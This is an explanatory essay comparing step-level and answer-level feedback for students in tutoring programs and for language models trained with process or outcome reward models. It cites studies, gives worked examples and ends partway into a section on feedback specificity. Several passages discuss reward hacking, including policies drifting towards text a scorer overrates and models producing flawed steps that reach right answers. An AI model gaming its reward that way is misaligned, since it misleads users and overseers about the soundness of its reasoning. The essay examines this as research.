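# When step-by-step feedback produces understanding and when it produces imitation, in students and in language models

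## Feedback on steps, for students and for language models

Process feedback is given on the individual steps of a piece of work, and outcome feedback only on the final answer. Teachers give both, as do the developers of language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), who call these process supervision and outcome supervision. Teachers and developers have a similar worry that process feedback may only train a learner to write steps that the grader approves, without teaching the learner to solve new problems alone.

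Take a short word problem. A straight fence is 20 metres long, with a post at each end and a post every 4 metres in between. Posts cost £7 each. What do the posts cost altogether? A student writes:

1. 20 ÷ 4 = 5, so there are 5 gaps.
2. That means 5 posts.
3. 5 × 7 = 42.
4. The posts cost £42.

The answer, 42, is right because five gaps in a straight fence need six posts, and six sevens are 42. But the student forgot an end post in line 2, then worked out five sevens as 42 instead of 35 in line 3, and the two mistakes happened to cancel.

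Outcome feedback on this solution is a single tick. The student keeps the belief that a fence has as many posts as gaps, now with a teacher's apparent approval. Process feedback marks line 1 right and line 2 wrong. How later lines are marked depends on the grader's convention. A teacher would probably mark line 3 as a separate slip. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), at the AI company DeepMind, counted every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, because their labels recorded whether the solution so far was still sound. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), at another AI company, OpenAI, judged no steps after the first wrong one in *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

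Uesato and colleagues also measured cases like the fence, using the trace error rate, which is the share of correctly answered problems in which at least one step is wrong. They wanted this measure because checking final answers against an answer key doesn't catch bad reasoning that ends in the right number.

### How a tutoring program judges a step

Computers have given students step feedback for decades. VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (2006) describes the programs that do this as having two nested loops. The outer loop chooses the next task. The inner loop runs once for each step the student enters towards a solution, such as a line of algebra, and can return a judgement or a hint. Programs without an inner loop mark only the final answer, which is outcome feedback.

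In *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (2012), VanLehn describes how the program judges each entry by comparing it with a set of expected steps for the task, some correct and some reflecting known misconceptions. For the fence, the set might include "6 posts" as correct and "5 posts" as the mistake of leaving out an end post. A student who types 5 can get a message about the ends of the fence. If a student types 9, nothing matches, and the designers have to decide how the program should respond. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, a program for high-school classes, treats an unrecognised entry as wrong. SQL-Tutor, which teaches database queries, accepts it on the assumption that the student may have found a new correct route. Often the feedback is only a colour. Andes, a physics tutor, turns correct steps green and incorrect ones red.

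Some tutors get the expected steps from a program that solves the problem in the ways students do, which lets them follow each student's own path. Corbett (2000) calls this model tracing. Aleven, McLaren and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed tools for building tutors that instead compare the student's work with generalised worked examples. All the systems reviewed in *The Diagnosing Behaviour of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* check whether a step is correct, and the mathematics tutors look for common errors more often than the programming tutors do.

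Feedback on steps requires somebody to solve the task in advance. VanLehn notes that a program can check an essay on why the sky is blue for the physics it ought to mention, but can help only with the mechanics of writing in an essay on why the blues are popular, since nobody can list the steps of that argument beforehand. Language models loosen this requirement somewhat. In *MathEDU* (2025), a model receives the question, a reference explanation and the student's working, and has to judge the answer, identify the incorrect equations and write feedback.

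A tutoring program also has access only to what the student enters. VanLehn distinguishes the step a student enters on the screen from the learning event in the student's head. A student who goes from 2.3x = 42.45 to x = 18.46 in one line has divided, got 18.4565 and rounded. If the line is wrong, a program that checks it as one unit can't distinguish a rounding error from a failed division. The amount of work each judgement covers is called the grain size, and designers mostly choose it based on which mistakes they want to catch.

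### How step judgements train a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, which training changes. A model that writes out its working for the fence problem will produce lines much like the student's, with the answer in the last one. Researchers call the written working a chain of thought. They call the model in training the policy, to distinguish it from any other model that scores its work.

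A model that scores each step of a solution is called a process reward model, or PRM. To build one, Lightman and colleagues had people label each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for ambiguous cases, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor idea. They gathered about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems, and trained a language model to predict the label at the end of each step. Given a new solution, the PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the score for the whole solution.

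Suppose the PRM gives each of the four lines in a correct fence solution a 0.95 chance of being right. The solution's score is the product of these, about 0.81. If line 2 of the student's version gets 0.10, the score can't exceed 0.10, even though the final answer happens to be correct. An outcome reward model scores only the final answer. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses a simple version of each model. Its outcome model outputs yes or no for whether the answer is correct, while its PRM labels every step "correct" or "incorrect" and then outputs a final yes or no.

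A PRM generalises from its labels, whereas a traditional tutoring program compares each step with a set of expected ones. A PRM can therefore score a line that nobody foresaw, but it can also score it wrongly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects to PRMs on this ground, describing them as learned judges that are opaque and open to gaming, and proposes checking each step with a program instead.

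The last component is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and an algorithm adjusts it to make highly scored attempts more likely. Uesato and colleagues used a simple form. At each step of a solution, the policy wrote 96 candidates for the next step, the PRM scored them, and the policy continued from the best one until it reached an answer or had written 15 steps. In the fence problem, some of the 96 candidates for the second line would give five posts and some six, and a good PRM would score one that gives six highest. The researchers then trained the policy on the finished solutions, which made it more likely to write the same tokens in similar contexts, and repeated the cycle. Other developers use the step scores directly as rewards. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process as a loop, in which a better policy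 writes new solutions that supply data for a better PRM.

In this basic form of training, feedback changes the policy's parameters directly, without giving the policy a comment to read. Feedback to a student, such as a red line, is a message that the student has to notice, interpret and decide how to act on.

Labelling steps by hand is expensive, and developers now produce many of the labels automatically, for example with formal proof-checking software or by searching for the first error in a solution. Some use no step labels at all. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a judging model only for the right verdict on a whole answer. The idea is that a model which checks the steps accurately will reach the right verdict more often, so the reward also strengthens step-checking. The distinction between process and outcome supervision is less clear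 in current practice than in the fence problem.

### Telling understanding from shallow compliance

To compare ways of teaching, it is enough to define understanding by three tests. A learner understands a kind of problem if it can solve such problems without feedback, solve changed versions of them, and tell its own wrong steps from its right ones. A learner shows shallow compliance if it produces steps that the grader approves but fails at least one of these tests.

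Suppose the fence student, after a few red lines, has learned to add one to whatever the division gives.

Retention is performance on the practised kind of task after a delay, with no feedback. The delay matters because some effects of a practice session are temporary. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles* gives the usual gap before a retention test as a few hours or days. Teachers want learning to last longer than that, and Pan and Bjork (2020) speak of weeks, months and years. The student who adds one may well pass a retention test.

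Transfer is performance on tasks that differ from the practised ones. It is called near transfer if the difference is small and far transfer if it is large. Adding one still works for a straight 36-metre fence. But if the original 20-metre fence forms a closed loop around a pond, it needs only five posts, because the last gap ends at the first post. A student who simply adds one gets six, while a student who sees why a straight fence has an extra post gets five.

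A teacher could also hand back the original four lines, with the tick still on them, and ask the student which are wrong. A student who has always waited for the program to colour the line has had little practice at finding errors.

The same tests work on a language model with small changes. The model has to answer without a PRM choosing among its attempts, solve problems unlike those in its training, and find the faults in its own solutions. Only the delay before testing is unnecessary, because a trained model's weights stay fixed until it is trained again, and it forgets nothing in the meantime.

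Performance during practice can't show whether feedback has produced understanding or imitation, because the feedback is still available and may be partly responsible for the correct steps. VanLehn notes that students sometimes guess steps rapidly until the tutor marks one correct. A student who did this on Andes could finish with every line green, as could a student who reasoned out each step.

Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, distinguish performance, which teachers can observe during practice or just after it, from learning, the lasting change that supports retention and transfer. Either can improve without the other. In an experiment that Tolman and Honzik published in 1930, rats that found no food in a maze for ten days went on making as many errors as rats that were never fed there. When food appeared on day 11, their errors fell almost at once to the level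 of rats that had found food all along, so they had been learning the maze before their performance improved. In a 1969 study by Stelmach, people who practised climbing a ladder with little rest did worse during training than a well-rested group, but had caught up by a later test. For a teacher, it is more worrying when performance improves without lasting learning. The review *Technology-mediated feedback in instrumental music practice, performance, and learning* warns that feedback which helps during practice can bring no benefit at a later test, or even leave people playing worse once it stops.

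For a language model, the PRM's score during training is the counterpart of a student's practice performance. The score rises if the policy gets better at the problems, but it also rises if the policy drifts towards text that the PRM overrates, which is a form of reward hacking. The training curve could look the same in both cases. *VeriGate* (2026) gives reward hacking as a reason not to rely on PRM scores as the main reward.

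### The hope behind process supervision

*The spectrum* (2022), from Ought, a research organisation then thinking about AI for scientific literature review, argued that developers should supervise an AI system's process rather than its outcomes. Some important tasks, such as forecasting several decades ahead, have no outcome that anyone can check in time. A system trained on outcomes will also eventually have an incentive to game whatever measure developers use as a proxy for those outcomes.

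The best-known statement of the hope is OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (31 May 2023). OpenAI wrote that rewarding each correct step directly trains a model to "produce a chain-of-thought that is endorsed by humans". It expected such reasoning to be easier to interpret, and warned that outcome supervision may reward a bad process. It also said that nobody knew how far its results would hold outside mathematics.

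In the experiment behind the statement, Lightman and colleagues trained only the scorers. A fixed model wrote a large batch of solutions, and each scorer selected the solution it rated highest. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their finding that the PRM picked correct solutions more often than the outcome model is therefore evidence about judging, but not direct evidence about what happens to a model that learns from the judgements. Even a developer who achieved exactly what OpenAI described would still need to run the three tests, because human endorsement applies to the text, and a model that complies shallowly can write text that people endorse.

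The main objection to comparing students with language models is that the causes of the human effects may not exist in a model. Psychologists explain those effects by attention, memory load and motivation. VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, a chapter for researchers interested in people teaching robots and software agents, calls engagement arguably the most important factor in whether students succeed in a classroom. Human tutors often soften bad news so that students can save face, and students who take a marked error as a judgment of themselves may get discouraged and stop trying. A model doesn't need to save face and doesn't tire. If some kind of feedback helps people only because it keeps them working, there is no reason to expect it to help a model. Other explanations don't depend on anything especially human. A mark against a particular step narrows down where the mistake is, whether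 a student reads the mark or an algorithm uses it to adjust a model. Matching results in students and models therefore don't establish a common cause. For each mechanism, researchers need to check what produces the effect in people and whether anything in the model's training could do the same job.

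## What step feedback adds to a verdict on the answer

Suppose a solution has ten steps, a learner gets each one right 90% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the answer. If the mistakes are independent, the whole solution is right about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). In the other 65% of cases, outcome feedback shows only that there is a mistake somewhere. About 60% of these failed solutions contain exactly one wrong step, which could be any of the ten, and process feedback shows which one it is.

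Credit assignment is the task of working out which steps caused a result. A learner can do it with outcome feedback alone, by comparing many attempts. Suppose a model is writing ten-step solutions. Its first step is sometimes good and sometimes bad, and it gets each later step right 90% of the time. Attempts with a good first step succeed about 39% of the time (0.9⁹) and attempts with a bad one always fail, so the difference shows up within about a dozen attempts. In a fifty-step solution, attempts with a good first step succeed only about once in 175. The model would then need hundreds of attempts to detect the difference, but only one if the first step were labeled.

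Credit assignment matters in practice because of how training algorithms use rewards. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, the model writes several attempts at the same problem. The algorithm then makes the tokens of attempts that score above the group's average more likely, and the tokens of those that score below it less likely. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* that every token in an attempt gets the same credit or blame. So when a ten-step solution fails because of one bad step, the nine good steps get the same blame.

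Those good steps also appear in successful attempts, so the undeserved blame tends to average out. But if every attempt in the group fails, their scores all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With five attempts per group, this happens about 12% of the time for the ten-step problem and about 80% of the time for a thirty-step problem with the same accuracy per step.

### Four versions of a programming tutor

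An experiment by Corbett and Anderson (1991) comes close to a direct comparison of process and outcome feedback in students. It used four versions of their tutor for LISP, a programming language, and the versions differed in the help they gave with errors. Every student worked through the same exercises in five lessons, from the basics to recursion, in which a function calls itself. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995), a review of the team's own work, describes the experiment.

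| Version | Help with errors | Mean post-test score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | The tutor responded to an error at once and required a correction | 55% |
| Error flagging | The tutor put the error in bold; the student could ask for an explanation, fix it or carry on | 55% |
| Feedback on demand | The tutor pointed out and explained the first error, but only when the student asked | 58% |
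| No feedback | The student could ask only whether the whole solution was correct | 43% |

Anderson and colleagues call the last version a no-feedback control and compare it to checking an answer at the back of the book, but in this report it counts as outcome feedback. The other three versions give process feedback.

The students took two post-tests without the tutor, one on paper and one in an ordinary LISP system. The three process-feedback groups didn't differ reliably from each other, and all three did better than the outcome-feedback group on both tests.

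Students with immediate feedback also finished the exercises fastest, in about a third of the time the outcome-feedback group took. The error-flagging group was second fastest, and the feedback-on-demand group was third. These times understate the difference in speed, because the outcome-feedback group attempted every exercise but failed to solve 25% of them, while students in the other three groups had to reach a working solution before moving on.

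Anderson and colleagues conclude that post-test scores depend mainly on which exercises a student has solved and understood. On this reading, process feedback made students faster, and the outcome-feedback group scored lower because it learned little from a quarter of its exercises. The results of the students who got feedback on demand lend this reading some support. In 90% of exercises, they wrote a complete first version before asking for any feedback, so they did most of their work without anyone judging their steps. They still scored as well as the students who were corrected immediately after every error.

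The experiment can't prove this reading, because the researchers didn't vary the number of solved exercises separately from the feedback. Students in the outcome-feedback group also didn't get the tutor's explanations or its advice on what to do next. The explanations may not have affected the scores much, since in another test of the same tutor they helped students work faster but didn't improve later results. A cleaner experiment would give students only outcome feedback but keep them working until they had solved every exercise. In a school with fixed lesson times, however, the slower group would solve fewer exercises and so learn less.

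This explanation could carry over to language models, since it doesn't depend on motivation or memory. A model can use up its attempts on a problem, as a student can use up time looking for a misplaced bracket. Under GRPO, a problem on which every attempt fails contributes nothing to training, much as LISP students learned little from exercises they didn't solve. Step feedback could help a model simply by letting it learn from more of its problems, even if outcome feedback would teach it as much given enough attempts.

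### How much an outcome can reveal about the steps

Would it get there, and how many attempts is enough? Two theoretical papers give answers that look opposed.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes requires no more examples than learning from step scores, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. This comparison leaves out computing time.

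A learner can look for step scores that add up to the observed outcomes, much as a shopper can work out prices from receipts that show only totals. If tea and cake cost £5 together, and coffee and cake cost £6, then coffee costs £1 more than tea. However, the learner might score the first half of a solution too high and the second half too low by the same amount, and still get the total right. If many solutions pass through the same position halfway, different first halves lead into the same second halves, and errors that cancel in one combination show up in another.

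For solutions of H steps, Jia and colleagues show that the error in estimating how well a policy performs is at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

where n is the number of solutions with known outcomes, M is the number of candidate scoring rules, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and C measures how well the data cover the steps that the policy takes. To keep the error the same, n has to grow in proportion to H³ × C. Doubling the number of steps then multiplies the examples needed by eight. That may be expensive, but it is far better than exponential growth, in which every added step multiplies the cost again.

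The result assumes that the true scoring rule is among the candidates and that the outcome is the sum of the step scores. A teacher's marks for the steps needn't add up to the mark for the answer. The fence student, for example, got the right answer despite a wrong line, and no amount of data about answers would show that the line was wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't cover step labels that contain information the outcome lacks.

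The remaining assumption, good coverage, is the hardest for language models to meet. Suppose that at each of ten steps, a good policy always makes a choice that appears half the time in the training data. If the position at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, the data contain each choice half as often as the policy makes it, and C is 2. If the position includes everything written so far, C is 1,024, because only one solution in 1,024 in the data makes all ten choices. With fifty steps, C exceeds a million billion. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for models that treat the whole text so far as the current position, which is the usual way to describe text generation.

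After Lightman and colleagues' work with human labellers, researchers began to estimate a step's quality without human graders, by having a model continue from the step many times and counting how often it reached the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) names human annotation and such continuations as the main sources of step labels. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding a step for the chance of success after it, which these continuations estimate, can lead to a worse policy, but that rewarding the change in that chance is safe.

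For example, suppose the chance of a right answer is 35% at the start, 50% after the first step, 20% after the second and zero after the third. The steps are labelled with the changes, +15, −30 and −20 points, which add up to −35. The labels always add up to the final result minus the starting chance, so a policy that maximises their sum also maximises right answers. They locate a mistake using outcomes alone. But they measure whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, so a wrong step that usually does will get a good label.

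Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, treats factory lines and chains of thought as the same mathematical problem and proves that outcomes can reveal very little about early steps. The main assumption is that every later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one. After d more steps, at most a fraction ηᵈ of the original difference remains, where η is below 1. To distinguish the good step from the bad one with a total error of at most ε, a test then needs at least

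(1 − ε)² / (ηᵈ × Δ²)

final results, where Δ² is the size of the original difference. This number grows exponentially with d.

Under the bound, a learner with a million results and Δ² of 0.1 can evaluate steps at most about 110 steps before the end if η is 0.9, but only about 32 if η is 0.7. Emadi calls this distance the critical horizon. Collecting more data extends it slowly. Doubling the number of results adds fewer than seven steps when η is 0.9. Making many attempts from the same starting point helps even less, because they tend to go wrong in the same ways. If their results have a correlation of 0.2, 500 attempts provide about as much information as five independent ones.

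Emadi then asks how often to inspect. A check partway through restarts the decay, since a step's effect only has to survive until the next check. Checks should be evenly spaced if all steps blur the signal equally, and closer together where steps blur it more. In Emadi's example, a chip factory has 50 stages and 10,000 test wafers. With η at 0.85, the horizon is about 47 stages, so the factory needs a check along the way, and one in the middle is enough. With η at 0.90, the horizon is 72 stages, so testing the finished wafers is enough. This suggests that a developer may not need to label every step in a chain of thought, as long as no unlabeled stretch is longer than the horizon.

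The two results are compatible. Emadi's explanation is that Jia and colleagues assume limited C, while C grows exponentially with the number of steps in long processes of the kind Emadi studies. Another difference is that Emadi's bound applies to a test that uses only final results, while the method of Jia and colleagues also uses the recorded steps. Their method gains from comparing solutions that pass through the same position. Two solutions hardly ever share a position if it is the exact text so far, but many do if it is something like "the fence has six posts". How much a model can learn from answers alone therefore depends on whether it treats differently worded solutions as equivalent, which experiments would have to test.

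Emadi's blurring can also happen for two reasons. Later mistakes can spoil a good start, as in the ten-step example, and a learner who sees only outcomes then has trouble finding out that the start was good. Later steps can also make up for a bad start, as in the fence problem. The bad step then hardly affects the answer, so a learner trained on answers loses few marks for it and will keep writing wrong steps.

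### Right answers and right steps

Uesato and colleagues looked for this in 2022 by measuring answers and steps separately. They used a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school word problems much like the one about the fence. For each problem, they had the model write 96 solutions, then chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. They also had people check the steps in 200 solutions from each system that had reached the correct answer.

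| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
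| Imitation, then reward from outcome model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the first two rows, the models make about the same number of mistakes in their answers, but the model trained on answers makes more mistakes in its steps. In one problem, that model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses six a day. It wrote that there are two days in a day, multiplied six by two and got the right answer. The step figures are rough. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if the researchers counted only errors that both raters found, and 31.7% if they counted errors that either rater found.

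Uesato and colleagues describe imitation of human solutions as process-based because the model learns from every written step, but imitation gives the model no feedback on its own steps. The last two rows give a better comparison of step feedback with outcome feedback. Both models started from imitation, then one learned from an outcome reward model and the other from a process reward model. They scored almost the same on both measures.

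A likely reason is that the outcome reward model had learned to check steps. Its training labels recorded only whether the final answer was right, yet its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with final-answer labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be particular to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers, and would expect outcome training to improve reasoning less in other subjects.

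On unfamiliar problems from the pre-algebra part of MATH, a harder set of competition problems, all the models got between 60% and 70% of the answers wrong, with no noticeable trend by type of supervision. Process supervision had improved the written steps on familiar problems, but it brought no visible gain on these unfamiliar ones.

In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues reported that feedback on each step (process supervision) clearly outperformed feedback on the final answer alone. They used MATH problems, a stronger model and far more labels than earlier work, but they trained only the reward models that score solutions. Their best process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. Its lead over the outcome reward model grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

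That comparison wasn't fair, because the researchers had trained the two scorers on different solutions. For a fairer test, they used the large PRM in place of human labellers and trained small scorers on identical sets of solutions. One learned from step labels, one from whether the large PRM accepted the whole solution, and one from whether the final answer matched the key. The scorer trained on step labels did best at every training set size.

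Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of step labels to credit assignment. If a solution is right, step labels and an overall verdict both show that every step is correct. If it is wrong, step labels also show where the first mistake is. Most of a model's solutions to hard problems contain a mistake, so one more verdict of "wrong" adds little. Lightman and colleagues also suggest that the number of labels may explain why Uesato and colleagues saw no such advantage. In Lightman and colleagues' data, a small number of step labels does about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and the advantage appears as the number of step labels increases.

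The study also tested the scorers on recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics competition questions, published too late to be in the model's original training data. The PRM chose a right answer for 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a simple majority vote. The PRM's lead over the outcome reward model was largest in calculus (86.7% against 68.9%) and smallest in the competition questions (53.2% against 49.1%). So the ability to judge steps carried over to new problems, though the study didn't test whether the ability to produce steps would also carry over.

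### Rewarding steps during training

Developers of large models haven't agreed on whether to use step rewards. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, learned from outcome rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts it with OpenAI's reasoning models, which many people believe also used process reward models (PRMs). People infer this from OpenAI's published research, but the company hasn't disclosed how it trained o1 and o3. Outcome rewards are attractive when a program can check the answer reliably. *VeriGate* therefore assumes that step scores are useful and examines how to add them without losing the reliability of checked answers.

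In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared outcome and process rewards in a very small model, with half a billion parameters. They trained it on GSM8K with GRPO and changed only the reward. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The process reward was the share of the model's steps whose calculations matched those in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They also tried three mixtures of the two rewards.

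| Reward | Right answers on 1,319 test problems |
|---|---|
| Process only | 63.73% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.40% |
| Outcome only | 53.75% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% |

Process reward led outcome reward by ten points. This fits the credit assignment explanation, since an attempt with a wrong answer could still earn some reward for its correct steps. But the process reward also contained some information about the answer, because the last calculation in these problems usually produces the answer.

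Adding a little process reward to the outcome reward produced the worst result. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted. That is possible, but they trained each model only once, and a repeat with a different random start might have changed the ranking. They describe the ten-point difference as indicative, and the dip of four and a half points is even less certain.

In their abstract, Palandye and colleagues report that process reward produced more valid steps, but in their own measurements on 45 of the test problems, only 22% of the solutions from the process-only model were logically sound throughout, compared with 40% for the outcome-only model and 60% for the mixture with 90% process reward. The process-only model also wrote the longest solutions and often contradicted itself. It had better answers but worse reasoning, whereas the models trained on steps in the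 study by Uesato and colleagues had similar answers and better reasoning.

The difference may arise because the reward credited each matching calculation separately and did not check whether the calculations formed an argument. Emadi explains that a sum of step scores can be high even when most solutions contain a mistake. If a policy gets 99% of its steps right, its hundred-step solutions will average 99 correct steps, but only 37% of them will have no mistake. Multiplying the step scores would measure whether the whole solution is correct, but a weak learner would get almost no useful feedback, because nearly all of its long solutions would score close to zero. Emadi proposes starting with the sum and moving towards the product as the policy improves.

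Liu and colleagues trained three small models, with between 0.6 and 3 billion parameters, on long chains of deduction. In one task, the models had to work out the price of a dish from a series of price comparisons. Half of the problems lacked a necessary comparison, and the correct response to those was "Unknown". When rewarded only for the final answer, all three models ended up answering "Unknown" every time. They scored 50%, because they got every unanswerable problem right and every other problem wrong.

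The researchers tried many versions of step feedback on this task, which looks well suited to it. They report that none gave a useful learning signal in any of the three models, on this task or on a second one in formal logic. They split the reasoning into steps by sentence, by line and by explicit markers. They rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately, and also combined the two rewards. They scored the steps using another language model as a judge, rules that checked the intermediate prices, and measures of the model's uncertainty. They give no figures for these trials, so it is hard to say how close any of them came to working.

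Palandye and colleagues succeeded with roughly this method, checking intermediate values against known ones. One difference is that their model could already answer a third of its problems before training, whereas the models that Liu and colleagues used solved fewer than 1% of the answerable price problems. Those problems needed up to fourteen steps, compared with two to eleven for the school problems in Palandye's study. Step rewards may depend on the model producing enough good steps to reward, although neither study tested this.

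Liu and colleagues got better results by adding one correct worked solution to each group of attempts, so that the algorithm always had a success to compare with the failures. The models had solved none of the answerable price problems before this change. Afterward, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 99% of them, the largest 39% and the smallest 23%. For these models, as for the LISP students with a quarter of their exercises unfinished, the main obstacle was having too few solved problems to learn from. Adding a complete solution at least partly removed that obstacle, whereas judging their steps had not.

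## How specific the feedback should be

Feedback can be "fine-grained" in two ways. It can cover smaller pieces of work (grain size) or give more information about each piece (specificity). A teacher who only puts a red cross beside line 2 of the fence solution gives feedback with a small grain size and low specificity. A teacher who looks only at the final answer, but writes a paragraph about why a straight fence has more posts than gaps, gives feedback with a large grain size and high specificity. In practice, feedback on smaller pieces also tends to be more specific, so an experiment that compares "fine" feedback with "coarse" may not show which of the two made the difference.

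### Feedback on smaller pieces

People who built tutoring programs long expected that feedback on smaller pieces of a student's reasoning would work better. VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, calls this the interaction granularity hypothesis (ITS stands for intelligent tutoring systems). Granularity here is roughly the number of inferences a student makes between one opportunity for feedback and the next. That number is high when a program checks only answers, lower when it checks steps, and lower still when it holds a typed conversation about the reasoning behind a step. A human tutor can give feedback at any point.

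Short chains should make mistakes easier to locate, and a hint is more likely to get the student to the next checkpoint. The hypothesis would also explain why human tutors had such a high reputation.

VanLehn collected experiments that compared kinds of tutoring and reported the results as effect sizes, which express the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. An effect of 0.31 would move an average student to about the 62nd percentile of the comparison group, and an effect of 0.76 to about the 78th.

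| Comparison | Number of effects | Mean effect | Share statistically reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on answers vs no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 | 40% |
| Feedback on steps vs no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 | 68% |
| Feedback on parts of steps vs no tutoring | 26 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Human tutor vs no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 | 80% |
| Steps vs answers | 2 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Parts of steps vs answers | 6 | 0.32 | 33% |
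| Human tutor vs answers | 1 | −0.04 | 0% |
| Parts of steps vs steps | 11 | 0.16 | 0% |
| Human tutor vs steps | 10 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Human tutor vs parts of steps | 5 | −0.12 | 0% |

Feedback on parts of steps did slightly better than feedback on whole steps when researchers compared the two directly, but it looks about half as effective when each is compared with no tutoring. The results conflict because each row draws on different experiments, with different students, subjects and tests. In one set of physics experiments, "no tutoring" meant reading a textbook, while in another it meant ordinary homework with help from friends and teaching assistants. The unit of measurement also changes, since the same gain in marks is a larger effect in a class where students' scores are close together. To rank two kinds of feedback, researchers have to try both on similar students with the same material.

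VanLehn infers from the direct comparisons that learning plateaus once feedback addresses individual steps. Students learn more with feedback on answers than with no tutoring, and more still with feedback on steps, but programs that discuss parts of steps, and even human tutors, do only about as well as programs that check steps.

Some of the experiments behind this varied little except the grain size. When the physics tutor Andes detected a conceptual error, it displayed about a paragraph of explanation. A modified version, Andes-Atlas, covered the same content in a conversation, asking first what acceleration is the change in, and then what the acceleration must be if the velocity stays constant. Students did better with the conversation in an early study, but the researchers hadn't properly matched the content. In three further studies, with 26, 21 and 12 students, the conversation was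 never reliably better, and in one the students who had it scored 0.34 standard deviations lower than those who read the explanation.

VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues ran seven similar experiments in which students wrote short essays on questions such as whether the earth pulls on the sun. If an essay lacked a necessary step, some students discussed the step with a human tutor over a text link, some discussed it with one of two conversational programs, and some read a text that explained it. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau*, a summary of this research, reports that in the first two experiments all four groups scored about one standard deviation above students who had only read a textbook, with no reliable differences among the four.

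The evidence for a completely flat plateau is weaker than the row of zeros suggests. An experiment would need roughly 600 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.16, and the Andes-Atlas studies had a few dozen at most, so feedback more detailed than step level could still have a small benefit. The advantage of step feedback over answer feedback matters most for choosing between process and outcome feedback, but only two studies compared them directly. Their average difference of 0.40 is close to the gap between the two kinds when each is compared with no tutoring. LearnLab acknowledges that researchers didn't design the studies to test for a plateau.

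LearnLab's explanation is that good instructors put steps close enough together for most students to get from one to the next. In the fence problem, a student who sees a red mark on "5 posts" has to work out that the fence both starts and ends with a post. Most can probably do that without a tutor asking about each end. When students get feedback only on the answer, they have more to work out themselves, and more of them get stuck.

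On this account, the right grain size depends on the learner. The one exception among the seven physics experiments is consistent with this. In that experiment, students who had never taken college physics worked with material written for students who had, and they learned more from a human tutor than from explanatory text. After the researchers rewrote the material for beginners, the tutor's advantage disappeared.

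Another possibility is that smaller pieces could help, but tutors handle them badly. Chi, Jordan and VanLehn suggest in *When Is Tutorial Dialogue More Effective Than Step-Based Tutoring?* that tutors often make poor decisions about very small steps. In related work that VanLehn describes, a conversational physics tutor called Cordillera repeatedly had to decide whether to ask a student for something or just state it. At first it decided at random. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the students' results to find a better rule, and 29 students taught with that rule outscored 64 taught with random decisions by 0.84 standard deviations. That difference is much larger than any VanLehn's review found between steps and parts of steps.

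It makes sense that a language model, like a student, could bridge a short gap alone. Suppose a model has the first line of a solution right and gets the second line right in one attempt out of three. Eight attempts will include a correct second line about 96% of the time, so scoring the whole line is enough to find it, and scoring its parts would add little. If the model almost never gets the line right, finer scoring is unlikely to help either, and the model needs an example to learn from, as the models Liu and colleagues trained did.

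### Explanations and error flags

*Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2007), a review of research on feedback, defines specificity as the level of information in the message. The least specific feedback only confirms whether an answer is right. More specific feedback marks where the error is, gives the correct answer, or explains what the learner has misunderstood. Specific messages needn't be long, and Shute treats length and complexity separately.

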